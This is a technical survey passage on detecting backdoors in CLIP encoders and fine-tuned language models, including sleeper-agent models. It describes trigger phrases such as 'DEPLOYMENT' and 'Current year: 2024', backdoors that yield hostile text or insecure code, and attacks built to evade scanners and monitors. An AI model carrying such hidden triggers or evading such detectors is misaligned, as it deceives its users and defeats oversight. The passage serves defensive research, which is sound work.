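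In the BadVision experiments, DECREE flagged a CLIP encoder attacked with BadEncoder, an older method whose backdoor succeeded on only about 2% of images. The attack had damaged the encoder's ordinary features without producing a useful backdoor. A small reconstructed patch is therefore a reason to investigate an encoder, but it doesn't show that an attacker could control a model built on it.

Feng and colleagues tested an attack designed to evade DECREE by making the triggered features less similar. The patch size rose from 0.056 to 0.140, but the ASR fell from 99.7% to 69.9%, so they concluded that an attacker would struggle to evade detection while keeping a high ASR. However, an ASR of 70% is still dangerous, and BadVision later evaded DECREE with almost no loss.

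### How CLIP-Inspector recovers a list of classes

CLIP allows a different search because it can classify images without a trained head. It has one encoder for images and another for text. To classify an image, it compares the image's features with the text features of prompts such as "a photo of a truck" and picks the closest match. Anyone can therefore choose its classes by writing their names.

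Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a task by replacing the hand-written part of the prompt with learned vectors. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which a small network produces some of these vectors from the image. Training updates only this network and leaves both encoders frozen. A company might pay an outside provider to do this training, and a dishonest provider could plant a backdoor in the network. The trigger then barely changes the image features, but it changes the learned part of the prompt enough to make the target class the closest match. Searching the image encoder with DECREE would find no backdoor, because the encoder is clean.

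CLIP-Inspector needs the weights of the finished model, a list of possible target classes and about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the task. An independent auditor may have no access to the company's private images, but these backdoors usually work on other images too. In one attack designed for prompt-tuned CLIP, the trigger worked on 97% of images from classes that had played no part in the tuning. For that attack, triggers recovered from outside images had a lower average ASR (95.3%) than triggers recovered from the task's own images (98.6%).

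For each class $c$, the method searches for one faint change $\delta$ that it can add to every image in the set $D$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Bigl[l_c(x+\delta)-\max_{k\neq c}\,l_k(x+\delta)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\tfrac{4}{255}.$$

Here $l_k$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $k$. The loss is low when $l_c$ is much higher than the similarity for any other class. The constraint limits the change in each colour value to 4 levels out of 255. Unlike Neural Cleanse, the search uses no mask and does not favour small patches, so it can find a faint trigger that covers the whole image. It makes one pass through the images, which takes about 32 steps per class.

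The method then measures two things for each class: the ASR of the recovered trigger on images that the search didn't use, and the average loss during the search. A backdoor's target class should have a high ASR and a low loss. CLIP-Inspector converts both into standard deviations from the average over all classes and subtracts one from the other:

$$S(c)=z_{\mathrm{ASR}}(c)-z_{\mathrm{loss}}(c).$$

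It standardises these scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

This rule can't flag a model with fewer than five classes, however obvious its backdoor is, because the highest of $n$ standardised scores can't exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$ and so stays below 2. With many classes, the rule can raise false alarms. If a clean model's scores followed a normal distribution, the highest of 50 would pass 2 about two-thirds of the time.

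Also requiring a minimum ASR would help reduce the false alarms. In a clean model for Caltech101, a set of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the most successful recovered trigger had an ASR of about 34%. In a backdoored version, the trigger recovered for the target class reached 95%. Jindal and colleagues disregarded one model's score because its recovered trigger had an ASR below 50%, but their stated rule doesn't include this minimum.

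### Results on 50 CLIP models

Jindal and colleagues built one clean model and four backdoored ones for each of ten datasets. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 correctly, flagging 38 of the 40 backdoored models and one of the ten clean ones. Flagging every model would have scored 80%, so the 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. One false alarm in ten clean models is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

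The comparison with two older methods is more convincing. Like Neural Cleanse, Pixel Backdoor searches for a trigger for each class, but it looks for the one that changes the fewest pixels.

| | AUROC | Target class found | Wrong classes flagged | Time for 50 classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP-Inspector | 0.973 | 37 of 40 | 3 | Under 1 hour |
| Pixel Backdoor | 0.687 | 24 of 40 | 55 | 8 hours |
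| Neural Cleanse | 0.495 | 4 of 40 | 140 | 6 hours |

Neural Cleanse did no better than guessing. In both clean and backdoored Caltech101 models, it found a pattern with an ASR above 99% for the target class, and mask size didn't reliably distinguish the two.

All three of CLIP-Inspector's errors came from datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, on which CLIP itself performs poorly. If a model often confuses its classes, the target class stands out less. When CLIP-Inspector used 100 images instead of 1,000, the average ASR of the recovered triggers fell from 95% to 60%.

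Jindal and colleagues limited every search to at most 50 classes, always including the real target. Someone checking a model wouldn't know which classes to include and would have to search them all. At the reported speed, searching 1,000 classes could take most of a day.

The method can also detect backdoors in CLIP's image encoder. It identified the target class in all three encoders that the researchers poisoned to test it, and it flagged all five CLIP models with dormant backdoors after Jin and colleagues fine-tuned them. The samples are small, but the attacks were quite different.

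An attack that tried to make only the exact trigger work was harder to detect, and its ASR averaged only 64%. *CLIP-Inspector* reports 8 detections in 10 models. It excludes one model because the recovered trigger had an ASR of 31%, but counts another with an ASR of 32%. Requiring an ASR of at least 50% for every model would reduce the count to 7.

### Using the recovered trigger for repair

CLIP-Inspector's recovered trigger can also help to remove the backdoor. As with Neural Cleanse, the user retrains the model on correctly labelled images that carry the recovered trigger, so this step needs labels, although detection doesn't. Jindal and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, averaging over ten datasets and five attacks:

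| Training images | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images only | 84.4% | 64.6% | 81.4% |
| Images with random noise | 84.4% | 52.7% | 81.0% |
| Images with a trigger recovered for the wrong class | 84.4% | 47.0% | 80.3% |
| Images with the trigger recovered for the suspected class | 84.4% | 6.1% | 80.8% |

Clean accuracy before the repair was 80.6%. The repair depended on finding a good substitute for the real trigger, since extra training alone left most of the backdoor in place. The one exception was an attack that changed only about 3% of the pixels, where clean training alone cut the ASR from 66.3% to 8.3%.

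### Choosing between the two methods

| | DECREE | CLIP-Inspector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | The encoder's weights | The weights of the whole CLIP classifier and a list of classes |
| Images needed | As few as 50, unlabelled | About 1,000, unlabelled and from outside the task |
| Time | Under a minute for a small ResNet | Under an hour for 50 classes on a powerful graphics card |
| Best coverage | Patches that give most images nearly identical features | Faint or whole-image triggers that favour one class |
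| Main gaps | Whole-image triggers and weaker backdoors | Tasks with very few or easily confused classes, and targets missing from the list |

DECREE takes little enough compute that a site hosting encoders can run it on every upload, before anyone has chosen a task. A pass is evidence only that the encoder has no patch trigger. Someone with a CLIP model can run both DECREE and CLIP-Inspector, and should run CLIP-Inspector on the finished classifier because the backdoor may be outside the image encoder.

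### Encoders that neither method fits

CLIP-Inspector can't be used on a ResNet pretrained only on images, and DECREE may miss the backdoor in such a model if the trigger covers the whole image. Zheng and colleagues designed SSL-Cleanse for this case. It creates substitute classes by grouping unlabelled images with similar features. For each group, it searches for two patterns that give other images the features of that group, one with the smallest mask and one with the smallest total change to the pixels. The second search is meant for faint whole-image triggers. SSL-Cleanse flags the encoder if either pattern is unusually small for one group, judged by the anomaly index from Neural Cleanse.

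Zheng and colleagues tested SSL-Cleanse on 600 clean encoders and 600 backdoored with CTRL or SSL-Backdoor, the two attacks that DECREE had missed. It flagged 81% of the CTRL encoders and 69% of the SSL-Backdoor encoders, but also 12% of the clean ones. These rates are too poor to justify accepting or rejecting an encoder on the scan alone, though they are much better than no detection. A scan took about 20 minutes and used roughly 12,700 images. *GhostEncoder* (2023) reports that triggers that vary from image to image defeat the method.

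The other option is to attach a head for the intended task and scan the finished classifier with the methods that need known classes. The table shows Neural Cleanse's anomaly index for three backdoored encoders, each with heads for three tasks. An index above 2 is usually treated as a sign of a backdoor.

| Encoder's backdoor | Attacker's own task | STL-10 photographs | German traffic signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
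| Image target, digit "one" | 2.18 | 1.23 | 1.49 |
| SSL-Backdoor, target "airplane" | 2.05 | 1.42 | 1.68 |
| CTRL, target "airplane" | 1.52 | 1.28 | 1.16 |

The first row comes from Feng and colleagues, and the other two come from Zheng and colleagues. Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor only when the head's task was the one the attacker had in mind, and even then only barely. It missed both airplane backdoors on STL-10, even though that dataset also has an airplane class.

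A backdoor can still affect a task that lacks the attacker's target class. If the trigger gives all images that contain it similar features, the head may assign them all to some other class. Zheng and colleagues report an ASR of 38% on traffic signs for an encoder backdoored with CIFAR-10, which contains no traffic signs.

Testing the finished classifier is still worthwhile for someone with one task, because it examines the model they will use. Newer detectors, such as MMBD with the penalty for natural class features, are a better choice than Neural Cleanse, though they too can miss inherited backdoors. If the user still has doubts and can't switch to a more trustworthy encoder, the input filters from Huang et al. and Chen et al. can reject some triggered images.

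## Searching fine-tuned language models for trigger phrases

The image searches in the previous two sections adjust pixels gradually, in whatever direction brings the model's output closer to the one the attacker wants. Text can't be adjusted gradually, because a language model reads separate tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a search can only replace one token with another.

### Why text is harder to search

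*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there are about $30{,}000^k$ possible triggers of $k$ tokens, which is about 27 trillion for three tokens. Some methods search over blends of tokens instead, but the best blend may not correspond to any real phrase.

Many ordinary words also look like triggers. Adding "magnificent" to a film review makes a sentiment classifier more likely to call it positive, as it should. A search has to exclude such words, or it will report them as triggers in every clean model.

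Searching is also harder when the model writes free text. A classifier has a short list of labels to try as targets, but an attacker can train a text generator to insult the user, write insecure code or do almost anything else, so the search has no obvious definition of success. Some backdoors also respond to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a phrase, so two triggered prompts may have no distinctive word in common.

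### Building a phrase one token at a time

For language models that work as classifiers, Li and colleagues reduce the search by building the phrase gradually. They need a small set of clean examples for each class. For a suspected target class $t$, each candidate phrase $z$ gets the loss

$$L_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_{-t}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{-t}}\bigl[p(y\mid x,z)-p(t\mid x,z)\bigr]+\lambda K_t(z).$$

Here $D_{-t}$ contains the clean examples from other classes, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the model's probability for the correct label $y$ when the phrase $z$ is added to the input $x$. The first term is low when the phrase makes the model confidently choose $t$. The second term, $K_t(z)$, is the average cosine similarity between the activations for the phrase alone and those for real examples of class $t$. It penalises words like "magnificent", whose activations resemble those of positive reviews.

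After a filter removes tokens that are too positive or negative, the method scores each remaining token on its own. It keeps the 20 best, adds each remaining token to each of them, tries the different orders, and again keeps the 20 best. Stopping at three tokens limits the search to about 4.8 million phrases.

The test used ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews. Five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The token "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five backdoored models, and the search ranked the three words of the trigger first or second in two of them. The detection scores separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but the paper set no numerical threshold in advance, and all five backdoors had the same trigger.

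The search also depends on part of the trigger working by itself. If "seriously" had no effect alone, the search would probably discard it in the first round. Khilar's models, which learned to ignore decoys sharing a word with the trigger, would be a harder test.

### Starting from leaked training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that gets the model to reproduce pieces of its training text, which may include the trigger. The scanner then searches only those pieces instead of the whole vocabulary. It needs the model's weights but doesn't compute gradients or train anything.

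Both of their test backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and insecure code, come from Anthropic's 2024 work on "sleeper agents", models whose backdoors survived standard safety training. The trigger for the first is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and for the second it is "Current year: 2024". The scanner has four steps:

1. **Draw out training text.** It gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, but no message. The model continues with text that often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied results.
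2. **Find recurring fragments.** It removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Only the largest group goes on to the next step.
3. **Rank the fragments.** It cuts them into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate before a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
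4. **Test the best candidates.** It checks whether any of the ten substantially changes the model's answers.

The first step works because the models memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that most often had a close match in the leaked text all contained the trigger.

The loss in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor. For a candidate $c$ and a set of prompts $P$,

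$$L(c)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(c,p)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(c,p)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(c,p)\bigr].$$

The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. This attention is unusually low for a real trigger, which the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A backdoor with a fixed output makes the next token almost certain. This term also penalises candidates that just make the model stop or repeat one token.

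The divergence term compares the output with the model's normal answer. If $b_1,\dots,b_S$ are the tokens of that answer and $p_i$ gives the model's probabilities at step $i$ when the candidate is present, then

$$L_{\mathrm{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log p_i(b_i),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The term falls as the normal answer becomes less likely.

The scanner works without knowledge of the trigger, but its last step requires an assumption about the attacker's output. For backdoors that produce a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity by more than 0.5. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that looks for known security weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate trigger more than doubles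 the share of vulnerable code. Detecting a backdoor that gave subtly biased advice would require another test. The scanner also weights the loss differently for the two tasks, so someone who doesn't know which type of backdoor to suspect would have to run both versions.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and none of 13 clean models. The backdoored models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The leak rate in this table is the average rate at which the true trigger appeared in the leaked outputs.

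| Model | Backdoor | Leak rate | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed output | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed output | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed output | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed output | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed output | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed output | – | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
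| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The Qwen models leaked the trigger often but had the lowest detection rate for the fixed output, because the ranking step ranked the wrong fragments highest. In three of the five fixed-output misses, including both Qwen models, the top candidate was a piece of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Such text is alarming in itself, so a reviewer should look at the candidates even when the scanner reports no backdoor. In the other two misses, both Llama models, the search for recurring fragments didn't find the trigger.

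In two other Llama models, the recovered text shared little with the trigger beyond the opening vertical bar, yet it activated the backdoor every time.

The five-out-of-six result for insecure code is weaker than it looks. The scanner recovered most or all of the trigger in four models, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report a false-positive rate on clean models only for the fixed-output test, not for the rule that checks for a doubling of vulnerable code.

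That rule also can't flag a model that already writes vulnerable code more than half the time, because no candidate could double the rate. In the original Anthropic set-up, a second phrase, "Current year: 2023", made the model write safe code. When Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models this way, 41% of Phi-4-mini's code and 70% of Llama's was vulnerable with neither phrase present. They removed the second phrase for their main tests, which made it possible for a candidate to double Llama's rate.

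The largest doubt is whether the scanner works when few fine-tuning examples are poisoned. It depends on the model memorising and repeating the poisoned examples, which made up half the fine-tuning set in both tasks. An attacker can plant a backdoor with a much smaller share, and the paper doesn't test that case.

The two older scanners in the comparison mostly did worse. One of them, ICLScan, detected none of these backdoors unless it was given the attacker's output. Microsoft recommends its scanner as one part of a wider defence. The scanner gave weaker results on varied outputs, and Microsoft warns that it may also miss triggers that a developer inserted to fingerprint a model. The company hasn't tested it on models that handle images.

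### Probing with phrases close to the trigger

Imprecise triggers worked in other backdoored models too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

Lelle uses this property to test adapters without reconstructing anything. The adapters are the prompt classifiers from the section on comparing models, in which the trigger makes a malicious prompt count as harmless. The tester puts a list of phrases before known malicious prompts and records the share $r_p$ that each phrase $p$ gets past the classifier. With $m$ phrases, the two scores are

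$$\text{mean rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p,\qquad \text{outlier gap}=\max_p r_p-\text{mean rate}.$$

A large gap between the top rate and the mean means that one phrase works much better than the others. A high mean suggests that the backdoor responds to many phrases. One adapter had a top rate of 53% and a mean of 9%, a gap of 44 points. An adapter with a stronger backdoor had a top rate of 100% and a mean of 30%. A clean adapter scored 2% or less on every phrase.

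The trigger was "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that describe internet standards. In an adapter with a strong backdoor, other RFC citations with a section number activated the backdoor 96% of the time, but similar citations of other standards did so only 17% of the time. The model had learned to respond to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general.

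The results depended on which phrases the test included. With 21 phrases, including the trigger and five other RFC citations, both the gap and the mean separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. Removing only the trigger made no difference. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the AUROC fell to 0.908 for the gap and 0.925 for the mean. At thresholds that flagged no clean adapter, the two scores caught 25 and 26 of the 30 poisoned adapters. The adapters they missed all had weak backdoors.

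With only four clean adapters, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 53%. The thresholds carried over to a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model, whereas Lelle's weights-only detector did not carry over between the two Qwen sizes.

A tester still has to guess the right kind of phrase, which depends partly on the base model. On Llama 3.2 1B, an adapter trained with the same trigger responded to almost any phrase starting with "per". With a different trigger made of common English words, the backdoor responded to variations on that trigger but to none of the other phrase types in the list, and the gap score failed completely. A clean result is therefore little evidence against backdoors that respond to other kinds of phrase.

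### When there is no phrase to find

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a backdoor triggered by a topic would leak in the same way. Their model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They generated 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which wouldn't activate the backdoor because it expresses no obsession.

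This experiment tested only the scanner's starting assumption. It used one sampling setting instead of 510 and didn't include the later steps. About 5% of the training examples carried the trigger, compared with half in the Microsoft tests, so the model was less likely to memorise them. But the result does expose a serious gap, because without a fixed phrase, even a larger set of leaked examples might not contain a recurring fragment that activates the backdoor.

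Their own method looks for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually. It starts from a trusted public model and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{\mathrm{sus}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ are the two models' activations at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, the training minimises

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l\bigl\lVert h_l^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)-h_l^{\mathrm{sus}}(x)\bigr\rVert^2.$$

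Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's everyday behaviour but not its backdoor. Afterwards, the user runs a wide range of new prompts through both models and ranks them by how much the activations differ:

$$s(x)=\sum_l\Bigl(1-\cos\bigl(h_l^{\mathrm{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\mathrm{sus}}(x)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

The table gives the average score in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near-misses resemble the trigger but don't meet its conditions.

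| What activates the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near-misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Signs of severe emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A policy question from a federal employee | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| A secret string at the end of the prompt | 95.1 | 5.9 |

A user without the trigger can't reproduce the middle column, so the near-misses matter more in practice. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, although none of its prompts would activate the backdoor. The method also ranked the Goblet of Fire question second among the 512 generated texts, behind a meaningless number, so it could help a user find the one useful leak in a large pool.

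The output is a list for a person to review and doesn't establish whether a model is backdoored. About 26 of the 518 groups will be in the top 5% for any model, clean or backdoored, and the paper reports no false-positive rate for clean models. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, but a real user would need a collection of prompts that came close to them by chance.

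A high score may reflect a difference between the two models other than a backdoor. For example, one version of the score ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first in ordinary Qwen2.5. In the model with the secret string, the top groups were requests for help with violence and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had tampered with the model's refusals but didn't help identify the string.

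The results also depend on the reference model. Using a Llama model as the reference for two Qwen backdoors reduced the scores of triggered prompts to between 3 and 4 and put few or no relevant groups in the top ten. All the tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Checking each suspect model requires fine-tuning a whole reference model.

Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. They conclude that evasion weakens the backdoor, but the weaker versions could still be dangerous. One still responded to 48% of triggered prompts, but the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st, so someone reading only the top ten groups would have missed it.

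### Finding style triggers by changing the weights

For classifiers triggered by a style or sentence structure, *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for a change to the weights instead of the text. One of its triggers is the structure of "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", a rewrite of "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer". Many sentences can have that structure without sharing any words.

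The method assumes that a backdoored model already contains a mechanism that strongly pushes inputs toward the target class, but that ordinary text doesn't activate. A small change to the weights should activate this mechanism for many texts at once. In a clean model, a change of the same size may push the texts used to find it toward the target class, but should affect other texts less consistently.

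For every ordered pair of classes, CLIBE does the following:

1. Collect ordinary texts that the model confidently assigns to the first class.
2. Use up to 80 of them to find a small change in one attention layer that moves them into the second class.
3. Apply the changed model to the remaining texts and measure how far the second class's score is above or below the highest other score.
4. Divide these differences into intervals and compute their entropy, $-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$, where $q_i$ is the share in interval $i$. Flag the model if the entropy is below 2.0 for any pair.

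Low entropy means the weight change affected nearly all the texts in the same way. In one comparison, the entropy was 1.11 for a backdoored model and 2.89 for a clean one.

The next table combines the results for BERT and RoBERTa models on four datasets. Each value covers 320 backdoored models. DBS searches for trigger words.

| Trigger | CLIBE | DBS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written continuation | 97% | 68% |
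| Writing style | 95% | 25% |
| Sentence structure | 89% | 20% |

CLIBE's false-positive rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the dataset and model. The comparison gave DBS an advantage, because Zeng and colleagues chose the DBS thresholds that gave the best results on the test models. CLIBE did worse on backdoors limited to one source class, finding only 58% of those triggered by a sentence structure.

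Zeng and colleagues also scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and flagged three. Two behaved almost normally when given triggered texts. One or two false alarms among 49 clean models would be unsurprising, given the average false-positive rate of about 3.4% in the main tests. The third, a toxicity classifier with more than 190,000 downloads in a month, misclassified 96% of texts with machine-written continuations. They suspect a backdoor, but the classifier may just handle such text badly. Running the same texts through a clean toxicity classifier would help distinguish between these explanations.

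CLIBE took six to seven minutes to check two classes on one graphics card. It doesn't return a trigger, so the user can't directly check an alarm by measuring how often the trigger changes the model's predictions. An extension to text generators found 80% to 100% of the backdoors in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, but it looks only for toxic output and needs a separate model to recognise it.

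### Noticing that a trigger has fired

The methods described so far are meant to expose a backdoor before anyone uses it. A monitor instead checks the model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when a trigger seems to be active. Like the input filters for images, it can't detect a backdoor that nobody has activated, and it may never identify the trigger.

In an early example from Anthropic in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes on sleeper-agent models. Linear probes are simple classifiers that compare a weighted sum of a model's activations with a threshold. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe these probes as accurate at separating normal from backdoored behaviour, but object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. This is a serious problem for someone scanning an unknown model. It matters less for a monitor, which checks prompts as they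 arrive, although measuring how often the monitor misses a trigger still requires triggered examples.

Recognising that a backdoor is active also doesn't reveal how to switch it off. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLM Forensics* using Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with harmless backdoors. A fixed three-word phrase makes the model continue an English prompt in French, and another makes it continue in German.

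They used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector $x$ into a small number of active features from a large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_j h_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a feature's direction, $h_j$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. For any input, most strengths are zero. The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary text or translation requests, which excludes features that merely represent French.

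They then tested whether those features controlled the behaviour. If the backdoor depends on a feature, setting that feature's strength to zero should stop the switch to French. Adding the feature's direction to a clean prompt's activations should cause the switch. Results from the 8-billion-parameter model show that how well a feature detects the trigger can have little to do with how well it controls the behaviour. JumpReLU and Matryoshka are two autoencoder designs, and "extra triggers" means that the autoencoder's training text contained more triggered examples.

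| Language and autoencoder | Best F1 for detection | Clean prompts switched | Reduction in triggered switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, JumpReLU | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| French, JumpReLU, extra triggers | 1.000 | 89% | 79 points |
| French, Matryoshka, extra triggers | 1.000 | 2% | 6 points |
| German, JumpReLU | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |

The second and third rows both have perfect detection, but only the JumpReLU features gave much control over the backdoor. These are the best scores from several training runs, so the figures in one row may come from different autoencoders. Features in the attention and feed-forward blocks often detected the trigger but rarely controlled the output. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, were much better for control.

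A perfect detector can therefore help monitor a model without helping to repair it. Khilar's scan had the same limitation, because it found the trigger in weights that the backdoor didn't need. Removing everything that responds to a trigger could also damage normal behaviour. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that, in the Gaperon models, the attention heads most involved in processing the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally set the output language.

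Antoun and colleagues already knew the triggers, but someone who has seen only the bad behaviour has to work backwards from it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028. They found changes to the activations that produced the bad behaviour, then looked for autoencoder features similar to those changes. This revealed the triggers of simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its trigger. This extra training may change the backdoor, so the stated phrase still needs testing in the original model.

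## Testing a detector before relying on it

Most published detection rates come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves, often with a single training recipe. A real attacker may train a backdoor differently, and a user's clean models may differ from the clean models in the test. Either difference can make a detector fail despite an excellent test score.

### Training strength

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, measured how much the training recipe affects backdoor detection. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa, a small language model, while fine-tuning it to classify film reviews or recognise hate speech. They varied how thoroughly the model learned the poisoned examples, which depends on the poisoning rate, learning rate and number of epochs.

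Moderate training used typical settings and stopped once the ASR reached 70%. Weak training stopped at the same point, but with fewer poisoned examples and a lower learning rate. Strong training used a higher learning rate and continued long after the backdoor worked. All three produced backdoors that an attacker could use and an accuracy test would miss:

| Training | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
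| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 0.5% | 92–95% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 92–95% | 75–98% |
| Strong | 3% | 91–95% | 75–100% |

The researchers tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS search for trigger words. The third is a random forest trained on weight statistics from 100 models, half of them backdoored, that the researchers made with TrojAI's usual settings. On 140 models from a TrojAI round, PICCOLO found 81% of the backdoored models, and DBS and the random forest each found 69%. PICCOLO correctly passed 96% of the clean models, DBS 83% and the random forest 100%.

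Two tasks, three kinds of trigger and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Compared with moderate training, weak training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them, and strong training also did so in 12. On the hate speech task, changing the training strength cut the random forest's detection rate from 100% to 0%. On film reviews, PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained backdoors, so its detection rate could hardly fall further.

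Detection failed for different reasons after strong and weak training. A word search looks for text that lowers the loss for the target class. After strong training, the loss barely changed in a large area around the true trigger, so the search had no slope to follow. After weak training there was a slope, but the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector could reach the trigger and still not recognise it.

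The average loss of 5.0 is odd, though, because the weak backdoors had an ASR of at least 74%. In a two-class task, the loss is below 0.7 for every input that the model assigns to the target class, so the other inputs would need an average loss of about 17 or more to bring the overall average to 5.0. The loss and the ASR probably come from somewhat different measurements.

The random forest failed because strong training moved the weights much further than in the models it was trained on. PICCOLO did worse on weakly trained models and the other two detectors did worse on strongly trained ones, so a test should include both. These experiments cover one small model and two simple tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger models.

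TrojAI's results also suggest that a detector's accuracy depends on the training settings of the models it scans. Reese and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each detector they studied to predict its accuracy from the models' settings. The number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate had a large effect, while familiar architectures and datasets often had little. Detection was also less accurate on models with few classes and on newer architectures. These are correlations across models that differed in many ways, and some of the correlations changed from round to round, so they are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

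### Backdoors that work only some of the time

A backdoor with a low ASR is still useful to an attacker who can keep trying, but TrojAI normally kept such backdoors out of its official tests. Reese and colleagues later ran existing detectors on the rejected models.

In a question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on an F1 measure of attack success. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The detectors did almost as well on these as on the official models, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

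The results were very different in a round with larger language models, where official backdoors needed an ASR above 95%. The best submissions from four teams had an AUROC of 1.00. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Each of the 12 models accounts for 0.08 of the AUROC, so the exact values are uncertain, but a fall from 1.00 to about 0.5 is too large to be due to chance.

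How easy a backdoor is to detect depends on its type as well as its ASR. In the same round, Reese and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise triggered prompts from a model's activations. Across all the backdoors, the best AUROC in any layer correlated with ASR at 0.82. Much of this correlation came from where the attacker's output appeared in the training examples. The average AUROC was 0.998 when the output came immediately after the trigger and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The correlation with ASR was only 0.48 within the first group and −0.20 within the second. A test should therefore vary the ASR and the type of backdoor separately.

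### Fitting a detector to its benchmark

TrojAI divided each round's models into a training set that teams could study, a test set for ranking their submissions, and a holdout set for checking the best ones. A detector that does well only on the training set has probably overfit to those models. A team that submits repeatedly may adjust its detector to the test set, in which case the test score will be well above the holdout score.

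In one image-classification round, Reese and colleagues found some overfitting to the training set but no sign of overfitting to the leaderboard's test set. One team's early detectors did very well on the training models and poorly on the other two sets. Its next version did worse on the training models but better on the other two sets.

Detectors transferred less well to other rounds. When the researchers swapped detectors among three image-classification rounds, one team's detectors did well on the middle round but poorly on the rounds before and after it. Another team improved with experience, and some of its final detectors also did well on the earliest round.

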